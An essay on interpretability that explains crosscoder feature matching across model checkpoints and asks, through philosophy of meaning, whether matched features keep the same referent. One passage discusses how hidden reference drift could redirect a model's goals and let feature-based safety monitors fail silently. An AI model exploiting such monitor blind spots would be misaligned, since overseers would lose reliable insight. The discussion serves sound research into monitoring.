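# What matching features across models can show about meaning and reference

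## Features, matches and the question of reference

Feature matching is a technique in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Researchers pair a feature inside one network with a feature in another network, or in the same network at an earlier point in its training, and then treat the pair as one item with one label. This lets them ask which features appeared or disappeared during training, and which ones a later round of training added. A match can also suggest a stronger conclusion, that the paired features mean the same thing. Whether it supports that conclusion depends on what gives a feature its meaning, and philosophers have several rival accounts of that.

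### From activations to features

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a fragment of one). A list of *d* numbers is a point, or equally an arrow, in a space of *d* dimensions. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied a small reasoning model in which *d* is 1,536.

Many individual numbers in an activation, called neurons, respond to several unrelated things, although researchers once hoped that each would correspond to one recognisable thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the two hypotheses that replaced that hope. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space. The projection of an activation *h* onto that direction, φᵀ*h*, measures roughly how much of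 the concept is present, and adding more of φ to the activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer holds many more such directions than it has dimensions, because the directions can overlap a little. Most matching work assumes both hypotheses, though neither is proven and the survey lists counterexamples to the linear one. From here on, "feature" means a direction of this kind found by an interpretability method.

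Finding the directions is a problem in dictionary learning, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes as explaining dense vectors by sparse combinations of unknown ones. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network with two parts. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z* of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction per feature, multiplies each direction by that feature's activation, and adds up the results to get *ĥ*, a reconstruction of *h*. Training minimises

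$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training produces a dictionary of thousands or millions of directions, each active on few inputs, but it does not attach words to them. Afterwards, researchers or a language model they use for the task collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, called its top examples, and write a label that fits them.

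Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Pythia, a family of open language models built for research, has 154 public checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 of them, from the random starting weights at step 0 to step 143,000. Fitting a separate sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint and comparing their dictionaries of features is a poor way to follow a feature through training. Each dictionary numbers its features differently, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that dictionaries that start from different random seeds end up with partly different features. A feature that seems to vanish between two checkpoints may therefore still be in the model but missing from the later autoencoder's dictionary.

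### How a crosscoder matches features

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that removes the pairing step by training one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several sources at once. The sources can be layers, different models, or checkpoints of one model.

Suppose that the models *m* = 1, …, *M* all process the same token *x*, and write *a*ᵐ(*x*) for the activations of model *m*. The encoder has a separate weight matrix for each model. It applies each matrix to that model's activations, sums the results over the models, adds a bias, and replaces negative values by zero (the ReLU function):

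$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a^m(x)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big).$$

The list *f*(*x*) is the shared code. It holds one number per feature for this token, however many models went into the sum. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the same code:

$$\hat a^m(x)=W^m_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x)+b^m_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Column *i* of a decoder matrix is the direction of feature *i* in that model. A feature therefore has a single activation on each token but *M* directions, and these may differ in length and in angle. Training minimises

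$$L=\sum_m\|a^m(x)-\hat a^m(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_m\|W^m_{\mathrm{dec},i}\| .$$

The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the summed lengths of its directions. Ge and colleagues explain that without the lengths, the crosscoder could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long, without becoming any sparser. With the lengths included, a feature's direction in each model adds to the penalty unless it is zero. If a feature does not help reconstruct one model's activations, training therefore shrinks its direction in that model towards zero.

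In an invented example with two checkpoints and one feature, the early checkpoint contributes 1.5 to the feature's sum on some token, the later one contributes 1.0, and the bias is −0.5, so the activation in the shared code is 2.0. The feature's direction has length 0.6 in the early checkpoint and 0.9 in the later one. The crosscoder therefore adds a vector of length 1.2 to its reconstruction of the early activations and one of length 1.8 to that of the later activations. The penalty is λ × 2.0 × (0.6 + 0.9), or 3λ.

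How far do the two checkpoints share this feature? The standard measure is the relative decoder norm, which Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, write for two checkpoints as

$$\frac{\|W^{2}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|}{\|W^{1}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|+\|W^{2}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|} .$$

A value near 0 means that the feature belongs to checkpoint 1 alone, a value near 1 that it belongs to checkpoint 2 alone, and a value near 0.5 that both have it. The feature in the example scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. The measure is a ratio because the raw lengths have no fixed scale. Doubling all of a feature's directions and halving its activation changes neither the reconstructions nor the penalty. For more than two models, Yu and colleagues use the same kind of share, and an even split among *M* models is 1/*M*.

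Papers use different formulas and classify features differently. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference of the two lengths by the larger length and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. They count values from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and values above 0.9 or below 0.1 as exclusive to one model. The example scores 0.67 on their formula, so it counts as neither shared nor exclusive.

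In the first large trial, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model and the rest, about 99%, shared. Minder and colleagues did the same with two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found that most of the features that looked exclusive to the chat version were artefacts of the penalty. Sometimes the penalty had shrunk a feature's direction to zero in the base model even though the feature was weakly present there. In other cases the base model had the information, but the crosscoder had reconstructed it from other features. A different sparsity rule, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and does not penalise the length of the directions, largely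 fixed both problems.

These faults make a crosscoder miss matches. The opposite fault, where one shared feature covers different things in two models, matters more for questions of meaning. Ge and colleagues argue that this should not happen because unrelated features are active on different inputs. Forcing them into one slot would add noise to the reconstruction whenever either was active, so training would separate them. This argument is convincing for unrelated features, but it is much weaker when the two things nearly always occur together, because sharing a slot then adds hardly any noise.

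Because the encoder sums the models' contributions, the shared code also does not show which model makes a feature active, as Yu and colleagues note. In the example above, if the later checkpoint's contribution is set to zero, the activation drops to 1.0, which is still positive, so the crosscoder still adds the feature's direction to its reconstruction of that checkpoint. When two models are very similar, even their separate encoder weights are of little use. The activations of Yu and colleagues' student model before and after training differed by only 7–12% of their length, so training the crosscoder determined the sum of the two encoders but left the difference between them close to its random starting values. To address this, their swap readout puts one checkpoint's activations into both of the student's slots and holds the other input fixed, so that the code varies only with that checkpoint.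 Most crosscoder studies do not do this, so their finding that a feature is "active on the same inputs in both models" is partly a product of the architecture.

### The item and what it stands for

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish these as a representation's vehicle, the internal item that enters into the computation, and its content, the outside condition that the item represents. Here "feature" always means the vehicle.

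Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space whose activity predicts and causally influences the presence of some concept. This working definition is sensible for a survey, but anyone who starts from it has already assigned the feature a concept, usually from a label. Barez and colleagues concede that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice.

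Three terms describe how a feature can relate to things beyond itself. Its extension is the set of cases to which it applies, which can differ from the set of cases in which it is active. For example, a dog feature that activates on a fox is in error, and such errors would be impossible if a feature applied to whatever activated it. A feature's functional role is what activates it and what its activity does in the rest of the model. Its reference is its relation to the thing or property in the world that it stands for, which is called its referent. Two features can have the same extension but different referents. In a standard example from philosophy, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, so "has a heart" and "has kidneys" apply to the same animals but stand for different properties.

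Williams and colleagues list four candidates for what makes a vehicle stand for cats rather than for dogs or cat-shaped things: the inputs that activate it, the outputs it leads to, the training examples that shaped it, and its relations to other vehicles. A crosscoder is trained only on how the models' activations vary together over a body of text.

### Three claims about a matched feature

Someone who reports that a feature matches across two models may be making any of three claims. The activation claim is that the feature is active on the same inputs in both. The role claim is that the same things activate it and that it has the same effects on the rest of each model. The reference claim is that it stands for the same thing in both.

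The claims are ordered by strength, in that evidence for each leaves the next one open, but a stronger claim does not always imply a weaker one. For example, a feature might keep its referent while a model uses it in new ways, much as "water" still referred to water after people began to run turbines with it.

The activation claim is built into the method. Lindsey and colleagues say that, in a crosscoder, a feature is the same across layers if it activates on the same data points, whereas earlier work required the same direction. In almost all cases, the shared Claude 3 Sonnet features also had closely aligned directions in the two models, and they took this to suggest that the features represent the same concept and perform the same function. They thus inferred both the reference claim and the role claim from the angle between two directions. That angle is weak evidence even about role.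 A direction can turn without changing its effects if the later layers turn with it, and it can stay the same while later layers change how they use it.

For a few thousand shared features, the directions had little in common or were even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way in these cases, though they had not looked into it closely and called their note preliminary. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later update from the same company, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues describe such cases as "same features, used differently". This description assumes that a concept can stay the same while its use changes, which some theories of meaning deny. The update leaves open whether differences between crosscoder features reflect real differences in how two models process information.

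The reference claim matters because a goal or value tied to a feature is directed at whatever the feature refers to. Suppose that training has given a hospital's scheduling model a tendency to bring about whatever its feature "patient recovered" stands for. If the feature refers to recovery, the model works towards healthy patients, but if it refers to the discharge note, the model works towards discharge notes, even for patients who are still sick. If the referent changes during training, the goal changes with it, even though the feature's label stays the same. (The AI-safety literature discusses a related problem, called an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goals are defined in terms of a picture of the world that the agent has since replaced.) It is unknown how often a model's goals depend so directly on a single feature. A change in reference can also undermine monitoring, whether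 or not the model's goals depend on its features. Barez and colleagues warn that a monitor built on features can miss dangerous activity, without raising an error, if the features stop tracking their concepts.

### The full tank

In an invented example, a model reads 10,000 log entries from an industrial plant. Each entry gives the reading of a gauge on a storage tank, along with notes by the staff. The gauge reads full in 2,000 entries, but in 20 of these the tank is not full because the gauge has stuck. For simplicity, the gauge is always right when it reads below full.

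| Gauge | Tank | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Reads full | Full | 1,980 |
| Reads full | Not full | 20 |
| Reads below full | Not full | 8,000 |

The model has a feature that is active on the 2,000 entries in which the gauge reads full. Researchers labelled it "tank full" after looking at its top examples, but it could stand for either the gauge's reading or the tank's level. If it stands for the reading, its extension is 2,000 entries and it has never been wrong. If it stands for the level, its extension is 1,980 entries and it has been wrong 20 times. The two candidates agree on 9,980 of the 10,000 entries. The other 20 are separating cases, in which the feature can track only one candidate, and someone who labels the feature from a couple of dozen top examples may well see none of these cases.

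Suppose we compare an early and a later checkpoint of the same model. The early checkpoint has no notion of a faulty gauge, because its world model (what it has learned about how things are and how they relate) doesn't distinguish what the gauge shows from what the tank holds. By the later checkpoint, the model has learned from the maintenance notes that a jammed float can leave the gauge at full when the tank is half empty. A crosscoder trained on both checkpoints still lists "tank full" as one shared feature, with a relative decoder norm near one half and the same top examples as before.

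That record is consistent with several histories. The feature may have stood for the reading all along, and the model later acquired another way to work out the level. It may have stood for the level all along, and the later checkpoint merely represents that the feature is sometimes wrong. It may have stood for the reading at first and the level later, which would be hidden drift, where what a feature refers to changes while the feature stays matched and keeps its top examples. Or there may have been no fact about which one the feature stood for at the early checkpoint, because nothing in a model that cannot distinguish a reading from a level could make its feature stand for one rather than the other.

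The crosscoder might miss even a change in activity. Suppose that the later checkpoint stops contributing to the feature on the 20 bad entries. The early checkpoint's contribution can keep the shared activation above zero, as in the earlier arithmetic, leaving some reconstruction error on 20 entries in 10,000. A second feature could remove that error, but the dictionary can hold only a limited number of features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found in a toy model that when a dictionary's capacity is short, a feature exclusive to one model has to be active often to be included. A feature that is active only when the gauge has stuck would be unlikely to be included.

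## The view that sameness of role is sameness of meaning

Which of these histories is true depends on what gives a feature its meaning. According to one theory, much older than language models, a feature gets its meaning from its functional role. If this is correct, a researcher who shows that a matched feature plays the same role in both models has also shown that it means the same in both. Looking for hidden drift would then mean looking for changes in role.

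### Meaning as use in thought

Philosophers call this view conceptual role semantics. It starts from the old idea that a word's meaning is its use. As Block (1997) explains in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, the theory counts as use both what speakers do with a symbol in conversation and the symbol's role in perception, reasoning and decisions inside a mind or a computer.

The word "and" is the easiest case. Someone who readily infers "p and q" from the sentences p and q, and p from "p and q", means *and* by the connecting symbol, whatever its shape. Block's other example is Newtonian mechanics. Students learn "force" and "mass" together, by solving problems with them, because no definitions in independent terms exist. For the same reason, a modern chemist trying to understand the phlogiston theory, an eighteenth-century account of burning, has to learn how its adherents reasoned with the word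 "principle", since no modern term plays that role.

A thought's role also includes the effects it would have had if the thinker's other states or the incoming stimuli had been different. So the tank feature's role includes what it would do on an entry with a stuck gauge, even at a checkpoint that has never processed such an entry. Two features can therefore be active on all the same training text and still differ in role.

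A conceptual role consists only of the causes and effects that bear on inference, decision and the like. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block 1986) compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects connected with human dining, even though herring also eat things and flee from things.

Block says the crucial question for the theory is when two thinkers' symbols have the same role. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not, they may mean different things by "tiger", or they may mean the same thing and disagree about tigers. Block doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between the inferences that define a word and those that merely express beliefs. He proposes replacing the choice between same and different meaning with "a multidimensional gradient of similarity of meaning". He admits that he has no way of measuring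 this similarity, and that the view is still more a framework than a theory.

### Concepts as positions

The philosopher Paul Churchland, whom Block lists among the theory's advocates, proposed a measurable account called state-space semantics. On this account, a concept is a position in a network's activation space, and concepts are similar to the extent that their positions are close.

In *Representation in Neural Networks*, Townsend (2023) describes a network that Churchland used as an illustration. The computer scientist Garrison Cottrell had trained it on 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 photographs without a face. After training, the activations in the network's hidden layer, between input and output, lay in one region for faces and another for other scenes. The face region was divided into male and female parts. Churchland took the average point of each part as its prototype,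 and faces whose activations lay midway between the two prototypes were ambiguous in gender. The network learned these positions during training, and its answers depended on them.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore attacked the proposal in a 1992 book. They argued that if a concept is a position in a space, two people share a concept only if they have the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties. Comparing the networks' units doesn't show which axes match, because two networks may have different numbers of units, and even if the numbers are equal, there is no reason to expect the third unit in one to correspond to the third unit in the other. Saying that two axes stand for the same property amounts to saying that they have the same meaning, and sameness of meaning is what the proposal set out to explain.

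The choice of axes affects what closeness in a semantic space shows. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) gives the example of a space for faces with one axis for nose width. If that axis is replaced with one for the weight of the face's owner, closeness in the space no longer predicts which faces look alike.

### Distances instead of positions

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that matching the axes is unnecessary. If closeness carries meaning, comparing the distances between points in one network with those in the other is enough. They published a fuller version in 2000.

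Their method records a network's hidden-layer activation for each of a set of inputs and lists the distances between every pair of activations. The same inputs produce a second list from another network. The similarity of the two networks is the correlation between the lists, which is 1 when the distances rise and fall in perfect proportion and around 0 when they are unrelated.

In an invented example, network A has two hidden units. Its activations are (0, 0) for red, (3, 0) for yellow and (0, 4) for blue. Network B has three hidden units, with (1, 1, 1) for red, (1, 1, 7) for yellow and (1, 9, 1) for blue. The activations cannot be compared directly, since they do not even have the same number of entries. The distances can. With rows and columns in the order red, yellow, blue, they are

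$$D_A=\begin{pmatrix}0&3&4\\3&0&5\\4&5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad D_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&6&8\\6&0&10\\8&10&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix repeats its entries across the diagonal, so there are three distances to compare: 3, 4, 5 in A and 6, 8, 10 in B. Each distance in B is double the one in A, so the correlation is 1. On this measure, A and B represent the three colours in the same way.

Suppose a third network, C, places red at (0, 0), yellow at (3, 0) and blue at (3, 4). Its distances are 3 for red and yellow, 5 for red and blue, and 4 for yellow and blue. The distances in A and C both have a mean of 4, and the deviations from it are −1, 0, 1 for A and −1, 1, 0 for C. Multiplying the deviations pair by pair and adding gives 1. Dividing by the product of the two deviation vectors' lengths, √2 × √2, gives a correlation of 0.5. Red and yellow are the closest pair in both networks, but the most distant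 pair is red and blue in C and yellow and blue in A.

Moving, rotating or mirroring a whole space doesn't change the distances, and stretching it doesn't change the correlation. But both networks must receive the same set of inputs. Laakso and Cottrell label each point with the stimulus that produced it, so their method starts with a shared list of stimuli and compares how each network arranges them. A crosscoder also needs shared inputs, with both models processing the same tokens.

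### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The inputs were measurements of the light from each sample at various wavelengths, and different encodings of them stood in for the sense organs of different species. In the first experiment, one encoding, called real, gave the network twelve numbers between 0 and 1. Another wrote the same numbers in binary, and a third, called gaussian, spread each number over five units as a bump. The fourth, called sequential, discarded the measurements and gave only the three digits of the sample's place in the list. A network could still learn from this because the list was sorted by colour, starting with 115 reds and then 120 yellows.

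In the first experiment, five networks learned each encoding. Each network had three hidden units and different random starting weights. The second experiment used the real encoding, now with 61 numbers, and a variant of the sequential one. Its networks had one to ten hidden units, but those with one or two failed to learn the task, so the results cover three to ten.

| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
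|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights (first experiment) | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and gaussian encodings with one another | above 0.8 |
| Sequential encoding with the other three | somewhat lower |
| Same encoding, different numbers of hidden units (second experiment) | 0.93 on average |
| Real encoding with sequential encoding (second experiment) | about 0.3 |

In the second experiment, the hidden-layer distances correlated with the input distances at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

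This is a good answer to Fodor and Lepore for networks that differ in size or starting weights, but a much weaker one for networks whose inputs are encoded differently. The real and gaussian encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any network had processed them, and the binary one correlated with both at about 0.6, so these networks received rather similar inputs. Only the sequential encoding was very different, and it produced the figure of 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which may be right, but they did not test it by training those networks for longer.

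Townsend repeated the full set of experiments from the 2000 version with similar results, then found a problem with the measure. He trained face-recognition networks with between 5 and 25 hidden units on two sets of photographs, one of ten people and one of fifteen. The overall correlation between networks averaged 0.83 on one set and 0.74 on the other. When he compared only the prototypes, one average point per person, the correlation was 0.07 on both. The networks all grouped each person's photographs together, which is probably enough to produce a high overall score, but the similarities between different people had almost no correlation across networks. In networks with 80 hidden units, the prototypes did correlate, at about 0.8. Since Churchland's account of meaning relies on the relations between prototypes, a high overall score does not establish sameness of meaning even on that account.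 Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly warn that representational similarity analysis, a related method from neuroscience, can lead researchers to incorrect inferences about mechanism.

### Fodor and Lepore's reply

Churchland called the colour experiments a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that the experiments address a different question. In a semantic space, each axis stands for a property, and a position on it represents how much of the property something has. In Laakso and Cottrell's spaces, each axis stands for a unit, and a position on it is the unit's level of activity. The experiments showed that different networks can be in similar internal states. Concluding that those states have similar contents requires a further argument, and Fodor and Lepore could not find one in Churchland's work.

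Laakso and Cottrell's argument is conditional. If closeness in activation space fixes content, as Churchland holds, then sameness of content can require nothing more than matching distances. Anyone who rejects that premise can accept every correlation in the table without accepting the conclusion.

Another of Fodor and Lepore's arguments should worry even people who accept that role fixes meaning. A few neurons might make an animal flee when they fire together. If the same neurons, with the same connections among themselves, were part of a larger brain, the same pattern of activity could occur without causing flight, because its effects depend on what else the neurons are connected to. A role includes effects, but the distance measure uses only the activations of a single layer. Two networks could therefore have identical distances in that layer even if their later layers used its activations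 differently.

They also doubt that similarity is an adequate substitute for sameness. Two expressions with the same meaning apply to the same things, but two expressions with similar meanings may not. Being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, and a man in that state is not dead. (Their second challenge, about how thinkers with different background beliefs can share a concept at all, is a separate matter.)

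The objection about similarity applies to the tank. If the tank feature is the only axis of a space and is either on or off, the distance between two log entries is 1 when the feature is on for exactly one of them and 0 otherwise. Suppose that at the early checkpoint the feature is on exactly when the gauge reads full, and at the later one exactly when the tank is full. Of the 49,995,000 distances, 199,600 change, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.99. Laakso and Cottrell described networks with an average correlation of 0.93 as having "essentially identical" representational structures, so by that standard a complete switch from the gauge to the level would count as no change.

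### The same inference in a language model

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, applied conceptual role semantics to language models. They argue that these models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning arises from the relations among internal states and the models have such relations. They conclude that determining what a model means requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, and that looking at its architecture, training data or training objective is not enough.

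Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders as a tool for examining internal states, knew the philosophical background. Their survey of earlier ways to compare networks names Laakso and Cottrell's work as the earliest attempt they are aware of, and adds that Christopher Olah, a co-author, later rediscovered the approach. They took aligned directions in Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model as a sign of the same concept with the same function. This is much the same inference that Laakso and Cottrell had made from the colour experiments, but on a far larger scale.

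Comparing the directions of features means comparing their positions, which Fodor and Lepore said nobody could do across networks. The comparison makes sense here because the fine-tuned model started out as a copy of the base model, so the axes of the two spaces still correspond. If a feature has the same direction in both, fine-tuning has left it in place. If the two models had been trained from different random weights, their axes would not correspond, and a researcher would have to compare distances or activations instead.

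The aligned features therefore give some support to the role view's conclusion. But Lindsey and colleagues did not measure what the features do in the later layers, which is the gap that Fodor and Lepore's neurons reveal.

Lindsey and colleagues guess that, for the few thousand shared features with poorly aligned directions, the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. A strict defender of conceptual roles cannot accept this, because if use determines the concept, a new use makes it a different concept, or at least, on Block's gradient, one that differs somewhat from the old. On this reading, the meaning of these features changed in fine-tuning, even though the crosscoder gives each of them one slot and one activation.

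Their use may also not have changed at all. Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on all the layers of a single 18-layer model and found that most features' directions drift substantially from layer to layer, even where the feature stays strong. A feature's direction can evidently change a lot while the crosscoder still represents it as a single feature. Distinguishing a new use from a mere change of direction would require tracing what the features do downstream. The features exclusive to one model are not much easier to interpret, since Lindsey and colleagues could not readily make sense of most of them.

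### What happens to reference

If role fixes meaning, the tank feature may have changed its meaning between the two checkpoints. At the early checkpoint, it becomes active when an entry reports a full reading, and the model predicts what usually follows, such as a note that the staff have shut the inlet valve. At the later checkpoint, an entry that also mentions a jammed float leads the model to predict a call to the mechanic. If the feature itself now has different effects when the float has jammed, its role and therefore its meaning have changed a little, even though the match and the top examples are the same as before. Its meaning has not changed if other features produce the new prediction and this one has the same effects as before. On this theory, a feature's meaning cannot change while all its actual and possible uses stay the same.

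A word's role includes its mistaken uses. Someone who takes a coyote for a dog applies "dog" to it, and a theory that counted this as correct use would imply that "dog" means dogs and coyotes. One popular remedy, reported in Block's 1997 article, is to look at what thinkers are disposed to correct. The later checkpoint might have such dispositions. If it withdraws its "tank full" prediction when told that the float is jammed, it treats the activation as an error, which suggests that the feature stands for the level. The early checkpoint has no such disposition, because it does not distinguish a reading from a level. Block also mentions the worry that two thinkers could share all these dispositions and still mean different things.

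Defenders of conceptual roles disagree about whether reference is part of a concept's role. Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, holds that it is. He argues that a role involves relations to things in the world, including past and future things, and that a purely internal role is not a proper conceptual role. The concept of green, for example, has its content partly because people use it to keep track of green objects and to recognise unripe fruit. On this view, the tank feature's role settles what it refers to. But to know the role, one must already know whether the feature tracks the gauge or the tank, and a crosscoder does not show this.

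Block prefers to limit the role to what happens inside the body and to treat reference as a second component of meaning. He was responding to a thought experiment in which two physically identical people refer to different substances because they live on different planets. According to Block, the two share a rule that determines a referent from a thinker's surroundings. If two checkpoints have the same internal role and the same surroundings, the rule gives the same referent for both. Reference therefore cannot change while role and surroundings stay fixed, which is the best reason the view offers for not worrying about hidden drift.

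Block's later article weakens that assurance. Fodor and Lepore had asked what holds the two components together, and why no sentence could have the internal role of "Water is greenish" and yet be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that conceptual role semantics does not restrict which roles go with which truth conditions, and that everyone who believes in both faces the same question. But without some restriction, having the same role and surroundings no longer guarantees having the same reference.

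Another case suggests that two people's thoughts are sometimes alike mainly because they refer to the same thing. A blind person and a sighted person can both think about water, although the thought plays quite different roles in their perception. Fodor explains this by saying that both have a concept connected to the same stuff. Block replies that his own theory can say this too, and grants that the shared referent is "probably the main thing here".

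Churchland ended up in a similar position. According to Fodor and Lepore, he came to explain what the axes of a semantic space stand for by their causal relations to the world, because an axis cannot get its meaning from a position in that same space. If causal relations to red things can make an axis stand for redness, they ask, why can't causal relations to dogs make a concept stand for dogs without a semantic space?

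## The view that the world and history fix reference

Externalist philosophers think that causal relations can help fix what a word or thought refers to. On their view, reference depends partly on things outside the person, such as what they have been in contact with, whom they learned the word from and how others use it. Two people could therefore be exactly alike inside and still refer to different things. If features work the same way, knowing every weight and activation of two models may not be enough to tell whether a matched feature refers to the same thing in both.

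### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) attacked two assumptions that he found in nearly all earlier theories of meaning. One is that knowing what a term means is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a term's meaning determines its extension, so that terms with the same meaning apply to the same things. By "psychological state" Putnam meant a narrow state, one that does not presuppose that anyone else exists. Being jealous of a neighbour is not a narrow state, because it requires a neighbour. Together, the assumptions imply that a speaker's narrow state determines what the speaker's words apply to.

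Putnam's counterexample, to which Block was responding, is an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. The liquid looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the liquids apart, an Earth speaker and his double on Twin Earth could be in the same narrow state, yet the Earth speaker's word applied to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. The narrow state does not determine the extension, so at least one of the assumptions is false. Putnam (1973) had already stated the conclusion more bluntly in *Meaning and reference*, writing that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

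The argument depends on the judgement that XYZ is not water. Someone might think that in 1750 "water" applied to any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, and that chemistry later narrowed its use. The two speakers' words would then have had the same extension in 1750. Many philosophers share Putnam's judgement, but it is an intuition about an everyday word, and nobody has comparable intuitions about what a direction in a neural network applies to.

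In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) in effect describe a Twin Earth for language models. They imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but a very different interpretation. If the community's texts had the same statistics as English texts, training on them would plausibly produce the same weights. Identical statistics are a strong assumption, since what people write depends on what their world is like. But if this is possible, an externalist can say that the two models' features have different referents, even though a crosscoder would match them perfectly, with every feature active on the same tokens and pointing in the same direction.

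### Chains and communities

Saul Kripke argued for a similar view of proper names in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. On his view, someone names a thing, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. A speaker at the end of this chain refers to the thing at its start, even if most of what the speaker believes about it is false. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give an example in a 2024 article on whether language models' words refer. Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he is still talking about Peano. If he referred to whoever best fitted his beliefs, he would be talking about Gödel, and his statement would be true.

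Kripke required more than causal contact for a name to refer. *Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) emphasises that, on Kripke's account, each new speaker must also intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. In Kripke's example, someone hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for a pet aardvark. This person's use of the name is causally connected to the emperor but does not refer to him.

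Tyler Burge extended externalism from words to the concepts in people's thoughts. In a 1979 article, he describes a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts that his belief about arthritis was false. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and experiences, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints. There, the patient's belief is not about arthritis, and it may well be true. The only difference between the two cases is how other people use the word.

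### Reference that shifts unnoticed

In 1973, Gareth Evans used the history of the name "Madagascar" to object to Kripke's picture. The name originally referred to a part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island, and later speakers followed him. Polo intended to use the name as his informants did, so every link in the chain seems to satisfy Kripke's conditions, but the name now refers to the island.

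Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that its users associate with it. For the first speakers, that source was a stretch of the mainland, but after centuries of maps and voyages, it is the island. Evans warned that dominance does not depend only on the amount of information, and he gave no formula for it, so his theory allows a name's referent to change but does not determine exactly when it does.

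Burge and Paul Boghossian later discussed what philosophers call slow switching, in which the change happens within one person's life. Suppose someone moves from Earth to Twin Earth overnight without knowing it. The next morning, the traveller's word "water" still refers to H₂O, so calling the liquid from the tap "water" is a mistake. Many externalists say that after the traveller has spent years drinking XYZ and talking about it with the neighbours, the word refers to XYZ. The traveller doesn't notice the change, because each day's use seems to continue the previous day's.

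The word may also keep its old referent in the traveller's memories of Earth but have the new one in thoughts about today's rain. Boghossian pointed out that the traveller could then combine a memory with a current belief in an argument that seems valid but isn't, because the word refers to different things in the two premises.

Slow switching is the closest parallel to hidden drift in the older literature. The traveller keeps the word and all its associations, and would describe water the same way before and after the move. For a neural network, new training would correspond to the new planet.

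### The disjunction problem

Causal theories have the same trouble explaining mistakes as theories of use do. On a dark night, a cow can cause someone to think "horse", and if a thought stands for whatever causes it, this one stands for horses or cows on dark nights. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Theories based on statistical information instead of causes face it too. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that if representing something is only carrying information about it, nothing counts as misrepresentation. A neuron in the visual cortex that responds to edges would also represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a piece of texture, all at once.

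Fodor's own solution was to compare the causal connections. Cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause them if cows did not, so the thought stands for horses. Applied to the tank feature, this test seems to favour the gauge reading over the tank's level. A full tank activates the feature only because a full reading does, and a reported full reading would still activate it if gauges no longer followed the level.

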